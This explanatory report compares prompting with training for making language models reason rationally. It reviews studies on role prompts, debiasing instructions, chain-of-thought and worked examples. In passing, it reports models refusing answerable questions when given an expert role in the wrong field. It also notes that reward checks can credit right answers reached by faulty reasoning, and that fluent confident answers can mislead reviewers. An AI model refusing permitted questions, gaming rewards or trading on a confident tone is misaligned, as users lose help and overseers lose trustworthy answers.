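# Prompting Language Models to Reason Rationally, Compared with Training Them to Do So

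## What counts as rational reasoning in a language model, and what can change it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and continues it. People use these programs to answer questions and make judgments, such as how likely a borrower is to default or whether a patient needs a scan. Psychologists have spent fifty years cataloguing errors in human judgments of this kind, and language models make some of the same errors along with others of their own. To try to get better judgments from a model, people can change the *prompt*, the text the model receives when someone uses it, for instance by telling it to be rational or showing it solved examples. They can also train the model further, which changes the program itself.

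Comparing prompting with training requires a standard of rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, count a reasoner as rational if it follows the rules of logic and probability. This definition covers what a reasoner believes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, also consider what it chooses, following an older division between theoretical and practical rationality. For a language model, "belief" means the probability it gives when someone asks for one, and "choice" means the option it picks, so the tests work the same way whether or not a model has beliefs in the human sense.

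### Rational belief

Logic provides the simplest rules for rational reasoning. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check the claim that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, you need to turn over only the A and the 7, because no other card could break the rule. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that five of the first 128 students to face this puzzle solved it. The most common answer was A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could disprove the claim.

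Most practical questions involve uncertainty, so reasoning rationally about them relies more on the rules of probability. Probabilities cannot be negative, and if a set of possibilities covers every case without overlap, their probabilities must sum to 1. Therefore, two things together can never be more probable than either one alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a betting argument for why beliefs should obey these rules. A person who has a confidence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and who bets accordingly, will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $105 to receive $100 and lose $5 whether or not the claim is true. Critics object that a person's willingness to bet may not match their confidence, since some people hate betting.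 The example still shows that the two numbers cannot both be right, and an onlooker can see this without knowing anything about the claim.

When it gets new evidence, a reasoner should also drop the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their proportions. Bayes' rule gives the formula for this. For example, if a condition affects 1% of a population, and a test detects 80% of the people who have it but also wrongly flags 10% of the people who do not, then someone who tests positive has about a 7.5% chance of having the condition.

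Picture 1,000 people. Ten have the condition, and the test flags 8 of them. The other 990 do not, and the test flags 99 of them. That makes 107 positive results, of which 8 are correct, or about 7.5%. In symbols, with $H$ for having the condition and $E$ for the positive result:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.075$$

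Most people, including physicians, expect a much higher figure. A common explanation is that they focus on the 80% and neglect how rare the condition is. Bruckmaier and colleagues also describe how people do substantially better, without any training, when the problem gives counts ("8 out of 10") instead of percentages. This is a human precedent for prompting, since only the wording of the problem changes.

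Bayes' rule does not determine the starting 1%. Starting beliefs can satisfy every rule above and still be odd. After seeing a hundred black ravens, two people with different but coherent starting beliefs can react in opposite ways, one becoming more confident that the next raven is black and the other less confident.

### Rational choice

According to the standard account of rational choice, a decision-maker should pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number representing how much the decision-maker prefers an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a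 utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

Philosophers still argue about hard cases for this theory, such as goods that are hard to compare and people who reasonably dislike risk. Tests of language models can avoid much of that argument by stating the loss from each possible mistake and asking for the option with the smaller loss.

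With two options and two costs, the theory reduces to a single cut-off. Let $p$ be the probability that some event will happen, and suppose that acting is right if it happens and holding back is right if it does not. Acting needlessly (a false positive) costs $c_{FP}$. Failing to act when the event happens (a false negative) costs $c_{FN}$. Both costs count how much worse off the mistake leaves the decision-maker compared with the right decision, so the right decision costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is then $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and the expected cost of holding back is $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is at least as good when

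$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge p^{*} = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes et al., 2026) applies this threshold to a university student at risk of dropping out. Needless academic support carries a loss of 100 and a missed dropout a loss of 1,000, so $p^{*}$ is 100/1,100, or 0.091. At a dropout risk of 15%, the expected loss is 85 with support and 150 without it. A model that puts the risk at 15% but recommends doing nothing because the student will probably stay has reasoned badly, even if the student goes on to graduate.

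The costs should change the threshold for offering support, but not the estimated probability that the student will drop out. If a missed dropout cost 10,000, support would make sense at a risk of only 1%, but the student would be no more likely to leave. A model that raises its risk estimate because the stakes are higher makes a mistake, even if it recommends the right action.

### Coherence and accuracy

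The rules so far mostly concern *coherence*, which is agreement among a model's own beliefs, stated goals and choices. *Accuracy* is agreement with the facts, and a model can have either one without the other.

Suppose that 40% of students with a certain record drop out. Model A estimates that one of these students has a 5% chance of dropping out and a 95% chance of staying, and it recommends no support because 5% is below the threshold of 9.1%. Its answers are coherent, but the advice is poor because the 5% estimate is wrong. Model B correctly estimates the risk at 40% but, when asked separately, puts the chance of staying at 70%. These two estimates are incoherent because they add up to 110%.

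Coherence and accuracy are mathematically linked. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that perfectly accurate estimates must be coherent, and that for any incoherent set of estimates there is a coherent set that scores better on accuracy however events turn out. If Model B moved from 40% and 70% to 35% and 65%, its total squared error would fall whether the student stayed or left, although the one estimate that was right would become wrong.

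It is less clear whether more coherent reasoners are also more accurate in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which greater expertise made doctors' estimates more accurate but no more coherent. In their own experiments with poker novices, amateurs and experts, however, more coherent people tended to be more accurate, even when coherence and accuracy were measured on different questions.

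Language models show a similar but loose connection between coherence and accuracy. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for the probability of a claim, then separately for the component probabilities that together determine the answer. The average gap between the direct answer and the one implied by the components was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two numbers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's errors were nearly twice as large as GLM 5.3's, even though the two models had the same average gap. A large gap is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, while a small one is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

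Coherence is also a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of the cases it measured met its coherence conditions exactly. Adjustments of typically 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, depending on the subject, would have made the others coherent.

Many studies also measure *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model which is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence doesn't help a user tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

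### How a model produces an answer, and three ways to change it

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its *weights*, usually billions of numbers, to calculate a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The program running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates any reasoning before its answer in the same way, and that reasoning then influences the answer because it is part of the text. Because of the random picks, the model can give different answers to the same question.

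Developers first train the weights to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this task differs from following a user's instructions helpfully. It also differs from reasoning well, because web pages contain correct solutions to the medical-test problem and plenty of wrong ones, and a good predictor has to be able to produce both.

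**Instructions** are the simplest way to change the result. A *role prompt* asks the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a rational investor. A *debiasing instruction* warns against a named error. *Chain-of-thought prompting* asks for written reasoning steps before the answer. All of these change the text that the model continues but not its weights, so their effect ends when that text is gone. Writing an instruction takes minutes, and the running cost depends mostly on how much the model writes in reply. Potash's 1,590 questions cost about $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, and about $70 with Grok 4.7, which used 7,200. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the more coherent of the two.

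**Few-shot examples** are solved problems placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. They also leave the weights unchanged. Someone has to solve the examples correctly, and the model has to process them again with every new question, which makes long examples more expensive to use.

**Training** changes the weights, so the effect persists without any special prompt. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. Developers must pay for the examples and the computing, and they need access to the weights or to a service that will adjust them. Small models require only modest computing. Yamin and colleagues trained models of up to 12 billion weights on one graphics processor at a time by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones.

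*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own answers. Each answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, based the scores on human preferences. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then used rankings of answers to another 33,000 prompts to train a second model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. Reviewers preferred the final model's answers 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given few-shot examples. However, reviewers can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

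*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses an automatic check instead of a reviewer's preferences. For the medical-test problem, a program would reward any attempt that ends in 7.5%. Developers use this method to produce *reasoning models*, which write long reasoning before they answer. It is usually the most expensive of these approaches because the model must generate many long attempts at each problem. It also needs problems with checkable answers, which rules out questions such as one student's true risk of dropping out. A check on the final number rewards a correct answer equally whether the model reached it by sound reasoning, faulty reasoning, or a lucky guess.

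### What "reliable" means

Any of these methods might raise a model's average score without making it *reliable*. A reliable model gives the right answer even when someone repeats the question, rewords it, and asks it about a different subject.

Two models that are both right 80% of the time can differ a great deal in how their errors are distributed. One might answer every question correctly in eight attempts out of ten, so asking it several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of its errors. The other might always be right about medicine, finance, education and marketing and always wrong about equipment failure, so asking it again would not help.

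The easiest thing to test is whether a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave each of their puzzles ten times to seven models from 2023, and the same model would give a correct solution one time and an illogical one the next. Rewording a question can separate this kind of noise from a persistent error. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and found that GLM 5.3's inconsistencies mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's inconsistency persisted in every wording.

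A *framing* is one of several wordings of the same decision problem, and the choice should not depend on which one is used. The dropout problem has the same structure as an offer to insure against a loss of 1,100 for a premium of 100. Buying the insurance wastes 100 if the loss doesn't happen, and declining it leaves a person 1,000 worse off than buying it would if the loss does happen. The threshold is again 0.091, so a model that supports the student at a risk of 15% should also buy the insurance at that risk.

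The effect of changing the subject is harder to test fairly, because a trained model may do well on cases that resemble its training examples without having learned the rule behind them. Researchers therefore leave whole subjects out of the training data and test the model on those.

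## Does telling a model to be rational make its choices more rational?

The simplest way to test an instruction to be rational is to ask a model questions with known rational answers, with and without the instruction. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, using sixteen questions from psychology experiments. Adding one sentence made the models slightly more rational. Longer instructions with more useful information did not help, and one made the models much worse.

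### One sentence about a rational investor

Six of the questions are about preferences. Three come from research on how people choose between gambles and test whether people choose differently when the same outcomes look like gains or like losses, whether losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and whether small probabilities get too much weight. The other three test whether people consider each decision in isolation (narrow framing), avoid gambles with unknown odds (ambiguity aversion), or are more impatient about a wait starting today than about the same wait starting a year from now (hyperbolic discounting).

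The remaining ten questions are about beliefs. Three test whether the model accounts for how unreliable small samples are, and two test for different kinds of overconfidence. The other five cover base rates, as in the medical-test problem; the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone; the gambler's fallacy of expecting tails after a run of heads; the four-card puzzle; and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

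One preference question has two scenarios. In the first, you have just received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or accept an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must either give up $500 or accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both offer the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues label this pattern "human-like", and they count an answer as rational only if it takes the certain amount both times. Gambling both times is just as consistent, but they label it "other" because their standard of rationality includes a dislike of risk.

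The study tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released between 2022 and 2024. Each model answered each question 100 times. The newest models are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which is now old, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

With no added instruction, the four flagship models did fairly well on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was usually right on all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight each, and Llama 3 70B on five. On the preference questions, they gave the rational answer only about 25% of the time and the human-like answer about 60% of the time. In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and preference question, the model gave the rational answer either every time or never, so asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would have fixed very little.

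Bini and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to "think of yourself as a rational investor" who decides by expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. The gain on preference questions is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the gain on belief questions is significant only at the 10% level. There were only six preference questions, so it is hard to know whether the gain would carry over to others.

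When a second role prompt described a "real-world retail investor" instead, the share of rational answers to preference questions fell by 3.9 points, and answers to belief questions barely changed. Both role prompts thus moved the models' preferences a few points towards the character they named, whether or not that character was rational.

The rational-investor sentence affected how the models described their answers more than how rational those answers were. With each choice, a model had to state its confidence and say whether its reasoning was mainly intuitive or analytical. On preference questions, the share of answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 rose by 6.6 points and the share labelled analytical rose by 11.4 points, while the share of rational answers rose much less.

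Bini and colleagues think the prompt works by changing the model's confidence and type of reasoning, because its effect on rational answers almost disappears once they control for the model's own reports of both. However, their answer format asks for the choice first and the reasoning label last, so the label may describe the kind of choice the model made rather than how it arrived at it.

### When more guidance made choices worse

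Bini and colleagues also tested whether a fuller explanation would help more than the rational-investor sentence alone. They tried two explanations, both beginning with that sentence, and used only the three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities.

One addition was a four-step procedure for calculating each option's expected utility from the levels of wealth it could lead to, with the steps shown. This is the correct method, but the share of rational answers was 9.9 points lower with it than without it. The results varied so much between questions that the drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. The study's standard answer format may partly explain this, since it put the choice first and limited the explanation to 50 words, leaving little room to calculate before choosing.

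The other addition was a summary of prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people actually choose between gambles. The summary described typical human errors and ended with an instruction to avoid them. Compared with the rational-investor sentence alone, adding the summary lowered rational answers by 28.7 points and raised human-like answers by about 20. The sentence had by itself raised rational answers by 4.0 points on these three questions, so the models scored roughly 25 points lower on rational answers with the summary than with no instruction.

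Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. They saw a similar effect when models forecast a random series from a chart. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made short-term forecasts that correctly reflected how strongly each value carried over into the next. When the researchers told them the general formula behind the series, the models began to overestimate this carry-over, as people do. In the original experiment, telling people the formula had made no difference to their forecasts.

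### Warnings against particular biases

A debiasing instruction might work better than a general appeal to rationality because it targets a specific error. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried such instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are also old models. They sorted biases into four families and wrote a different instruction for each.

| Family | What the instruction said | What the researchers measured | Change in points |
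|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Think carefully, use only objective facts, consider all options fairly | Answers that match the model's answer when the question has no biasing detail | −4.4 |
| Information processing | Judge only the content, because the order is random and irrelevant | Independence from the order of two items | −0.9 |
| Social | Use only the given facts, avoid stereotypes, say "Unknown" if unsure | Correct answers | +5.9 |
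| Response | The options are in random order | Independence from the order of the options | +40.5 |

Some or all of the 40.5-point gain could come from shuffling the options rather than from the instruction. One prompt listed the options in a fixed order with no comment. For the other, the researchers shuffled the options and also told the model that the order was random. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better". If that option always comes first, the model picks the first option 100% of the time. If the researchers shuffle three options, it picks the first one about a third of the time, even though its opinion is the same.

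In the test for information processing, Huang and colleagues showed the models two answers to a question and asked which was better, then swapped the order and asked again. Without any warning about order, GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed with the order in 30% of cases, Llama's in 56% and Qwen's in 66%. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference. Asking in both orders and discarding any preference that flips is a better way to get a fair verdict.

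In the judgment family, both prompts contained the same biasing detail, but only one included the instruction to think carefully. In a typical question, a manager has to estimate how likely a new product is to fail, and the biasing detail is that another company's product recently failed. Huang and colleagues count the model as accurate if its estimate matches the one it gives without that detail.

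The instruction's effect varied widely between biases. The share of matching answers fell most for hyperbolic discounting, by 21.0 points (from 42.8% to 21.8%). It fell by 19.6 points for the disposition effect, which is the habit of selling investments that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it. It fell by 16.6 points for mental accounting, which means treating money differently depending on where it came from or what it is for. The instruction helped with some other biases. Matching answers rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing, and from 16.5% to 24.2% for the illusion of control, which is overestimating one's influence over events.

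These figures suggest that telling the models to be careful and objective did not reliably protect them from irrelevant details, but they don't prove that the instruction made the models less rational. A similar product's recent failure can be real evidence about the new one, so a good reasoner might adjust the estimate. The instruction could also make a model more cautious in general, which would change its answers for reasons unrelated to the biasing detail.

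### More detailed prompts

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, studied a wider range of prompts and models. With psychologists' help, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases and made 25 versions of each by changing things such as names and numbers. They wrote every version at five levels of detail and tested 45 models. The first level is little more than the question, the second states clearly what the model should do, and the third breaks the task into parts. The fourth describes a good answer, with words such as "objective", "accurate" and "fair", and the fifth adds true background information.

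More detail helped most with availability bias, the tendency to judge an event likely because an example comes easily to mind. One scenario is about whether to take a flight after hearing about a plane crash. The share of answers that avoided this bias rose from 72.2% at the first level of detail to 87.1% at the fourth.

Other biases responded differently. Resistance to anchoring was highest at the second level, where the prompt only clarified the task. Overattribution, or blaming someone's character for behaviour that their circumstances might explain, got worse with more detail, and the share of answers that avoided it fell from 66.7% at the first level to 52.3% at the third. Knipper and colleagues suspect that the extra text drew attention to the parts of the scenario that encourage the error.

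The third and fourth levels include appeals to rationality, but also lists of subtasks and other details, so it is hard to say what caused the gains. The closest thing to a separate test is the step from the third level to the fourth, which added the description of a good answer. Between those two levels, the share of answers that avoided bias, averaged over the eight biases, rose only from 64.4% to 65.5%.

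Some answers scored as biased are easy to defend. One scenario asks who is more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who has tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who is formally dressed. Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin because his clothes are more typical of creative fields. Knipper and colleagues score this choice as biased and "it could be either" as unbiased. But if photographers are more likely than other people to dress like Benjamin, he is the more likely photographer by Bayes' rule. A prompt that made the model say "either" would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

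### Expert roles

People are often advised to tell a model that it is an expert. Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested this on six models with nearly 500 very difficult questions in science, engineering and law. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, expert roles brought no consistent gain in accuracy, and matching the role to the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference. Telling the model to answer as a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six models. When the role was an expert in the wrong field, models sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, in some cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts.

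*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that giving a model an expert role could make it less accurate on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short description of an expert, and 66.3% with a long one. In one probability problem from another test, a model without a role correctly found that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3. In the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, although there is only one.

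Expert roles did raise scores for writing, extracting information from a text, and answering science and engineering questions when another model graded the written answers. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to better structure and tone. On one test, a "safety monitor" role also raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. A description of a person can convey this kind of style and policy, but it can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know or correct a calculation that it gets wrong.

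The same distinction matters for someone evaluating the result. A well-organized answer in a confident, professional tone looks like an expert's work, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may have little else to judge it by.

### Which errors an instruction can fix

An instruction seems most useful when it gives the model a simple, specific task. In the social questions from *CogBias*, for instance, the right answer to an ambiguous story was that nobody could tell. The instruction told the models to say "Unknown" if unsure, which they could do without becoming better reasoners.

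Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tried an instruction of this kind on seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. These models are newer than those in most of the other studies, though no longer the strongest. The scenarios came from the same collection as Huang and colleagues' judgment questions. The instruction was a single line telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and it didn't mention bias or rationality. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it, while letting the models think for longer did not reduce it. The result needs a larger test because it rests on only five scenarios and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

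Instructions that specify a procedure have also reduced social stereotyping. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) got the largest reduction by having a model revise its own answer in set steps, while training alone helped only modestly.

Being specific is not enough, however. The four-step procedure for expected utility was specific, but it required a calculation that a model can get wrong or skip. The warning to ignore the order of two answers was also specific, but it gave the model no way to do so. Restating a number or saying "Unknown" is much easier, and a user can see at once whether the model has done it.

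A prompt can also warn against an error the model doesn't make. In Kraishan's tests of six biases, the models erred in the same direction as people only on anchoring. They reliably moved in the opposite direction on framing and leaned that way, though less reliably, on three others. If a model already overcorrects for a human bias, a warning against that bias could make its answers worse.

Even when instructions help, most errors remain. The flagship models in Bini and colleagues' study gave rational answers to about 25% of the preference questions, and the average gain from the rational-investor sentence would raise that to about 29%. In Knipper and colleagues' study, the average share of answers that avoided bias rose from 61.0% with the least detailed prompts to 65.5% with the most detailed ones, so about a third were still biased.

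Switching models had a much larger effect. Averaged over all the prompts, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 avoided bias in 82% of their answers to Knipper and colleagues' scenarios, compared with 43% for the smallest Qwen model. But newer models aren't always more rational. In Bini and colleagues' study, the flagship models answered belief questions rationally 41 points more often than their predecessors, but preference questions 23 points less often. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback taught the newer models to share people's preferences, including the irrational ones.

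## Do step-by-step instructions and worked examples improve accuracy?

In 2022, asking models to write out their steps or showing them solved problems greatly improved their accuracy in arithmetic. Both kinds of prompt come closer to giving a model a method for finding the answer, which telling it to be rational doesn't do. They help recent models much less, mainly because developers now train models to write out their reasoning unprompted.

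### Why written steps can help

Chain-of-thought prompting began with solved examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight arithmetic problems in the prompt and wrote out the reasoning for each. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems.

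A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model scored 48.7% with eight examples that included written reasoning, but 15.6% with eight examples that gave only answers.

Writing out steps can help because a model generates each word from the text before it, including its own. In the medical-test problem, a model that answers immediately has to get from the three percentages to 7.5% without writing any intermediate results. If it first writes that 8 of the positive results are correct and 99 are false, it only has to divide 8 by 107. But a mistake in an early step also stays in the text and can make later steps wrong.

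Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the model just needs more computation, so they had it write a row of dots before answering. The other was that writing out the reasoning helps the model access relevant knowledge. If so, the reasoning should also help when it comes after the answer, so they had the model write it there. Neither version did noticeably better than answering directly.

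The method had limits from the start. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered without writing steps. Kojima and colleagues' sentence also lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Calculation benefits more than judgment

That difference between arithmetic and common sense has held up across many studies. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, asking for written steps raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

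Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no gain on commonsense questions or reading comprehension. On MMLU, which tests academic and professional subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker because it partly reflects whether the model did a calculation, but the finding fits the other results.

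To find out whether written steps help with planning a solution or carrying it out, the researchers had models write a plan for each problem, such as a short Python program. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it in writing. In a third version, ordinary software executed the plan. On many of the datasets, having a plan explained little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and using the software was usually better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mostly with carrying out calculations, and giving the model a calculator or letting it run code is more reliable when the user can do so.

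Some of the rational reasoning in this report is calculation of this kind. Once the prompt states a dropout risk of 15% and the two losses, finding the better option takes a few lines of arithmetic, and written steps should help. But there is no agreed formula for estimating that risk from a student's record, and the task looks more like those on which steps added less than a point.

### Models that reason unprompted

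Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton tested the method on harder questions and newer models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). They gave eight models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. For the five ordinary models, "Think step by step" improved average accuracy over an immediate answer by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash).

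The answers also became more variable. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. Average accuracy can rise even when this share falls. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 25 times out of 25 and another only 5 times. If writing out steps changes these counts to 23 and 15, average accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but the model no longer answers either question correctly every time. The steps differ somewhat from one attempt to the next, and some attempts contain a mistake.

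The other three were reasoning models, and the prompt barely changed their average accuracy. It rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer.

Even for ordinary models, the gains depend on the baseline. Meincke and colleagues compared against immediate answers, which they got by forbidding any explanation in the prompt. Without that instruction, many of the models wrote out their reasoning anyway, so users who don't forbid explanations should expect a smaller benefit from asking for them.

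This may be why an attempt to replicate the original results failed. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) told models where to write their final answer but let them reason first. They tested six models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on 750 hand-checked questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed average accuracy by 0 points. GPT-4o's responses grew from 531 characters to 931, but its accuracy barely changed.

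Vaugrante and colleagues also tested four other published effects. Expert roles and emotional appeals ("This is very important to my career") each added about 1 point, which could easily be chance. Telling the model that the user was well or poorly educated made no significant difference. Repeating the question helped the two Llama models but none of the others.

The study used only 150 questions from each of five benchmarks, so it could have missed moderate effects for particular models. Llama 3 70B gained 8.7 points from step-by-step prompting on one set of questions and lost 11.3 on another, and only the loss was statistically significant. But some of the original claims were weak. The researchers who introduced the emotional appeals reported a relative improvement of 115%, a figure based on the best of 11 appeals. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the same published figures that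 the average appeal improved results on those tasks by 4.4%.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much unprompted reasoning distorts comparisons between step-by-step and answer-only prompts. One of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a current commercial model, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. When they asked it for only the final answer to 398 competition mathematics problems, 79% of its answers still ran past 16 tokens. All 80 of the long answers they sampled from this model contained a reasoning step. Step-by-step prompting gained 2.7 points over asking for only the final answer.

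The researchers then prevented the hidden reasoning by writing the start of the answer themselves and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. The gain over these forced answers was 16.0 points. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to ask for steps instead of a bare answer. The larger one is closer to the value of written reasoning itself, although starting a model's reply can also change how it answers.

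Smaller models behaved similarly. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models not to show any working "under any circumstances", but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Forcing direct answers, rather than just requesting them, changed which of two models appeared to gain more from reasoning step by step in about one pair in five. This casts doubt on many published rankings, because 16 of the 20 earlier comparisons they reviewed did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer.

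Users can no longer turn off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Written steps still matter for accuracy, but these models learn to produce them in training, whereas earlier models had to be prompted to do so.

### What a model takes from worked examples

Solved examples can show exactly how to solve a problem, so they might seem to offer more than an instruction. Putting errors in the solutions is one way to test whether a model learns from them.

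Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models on tasks such as deciding whether a piece of text is positive or negative. They usually put 16 examples in the prompt, which improved accuracy a great deal. When they replaced the correct label on each example with one drawn at random from the possible labels, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points.

Other changes to the examples reduced accuracy more. Keeping the labels but taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The examples seem to have worked mostly by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were possible. Correct labels mattered more in some cases. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 10 points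 on classification when every label was wrong.

A label gives only the answer, so Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, changed the reasoning instead. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one notes that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The table gives the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K with different examples in the prompt.

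| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Reasoning with the steps out of order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning about numbers and topics not in the question | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points, compared with 33 for examples with valid reasoning. When the model reached a right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid, so it had evidently not copied their logic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to do this arithmetic in its earlier training, and that the examples mainly showed it that it should write relevant steps in a sensible order.

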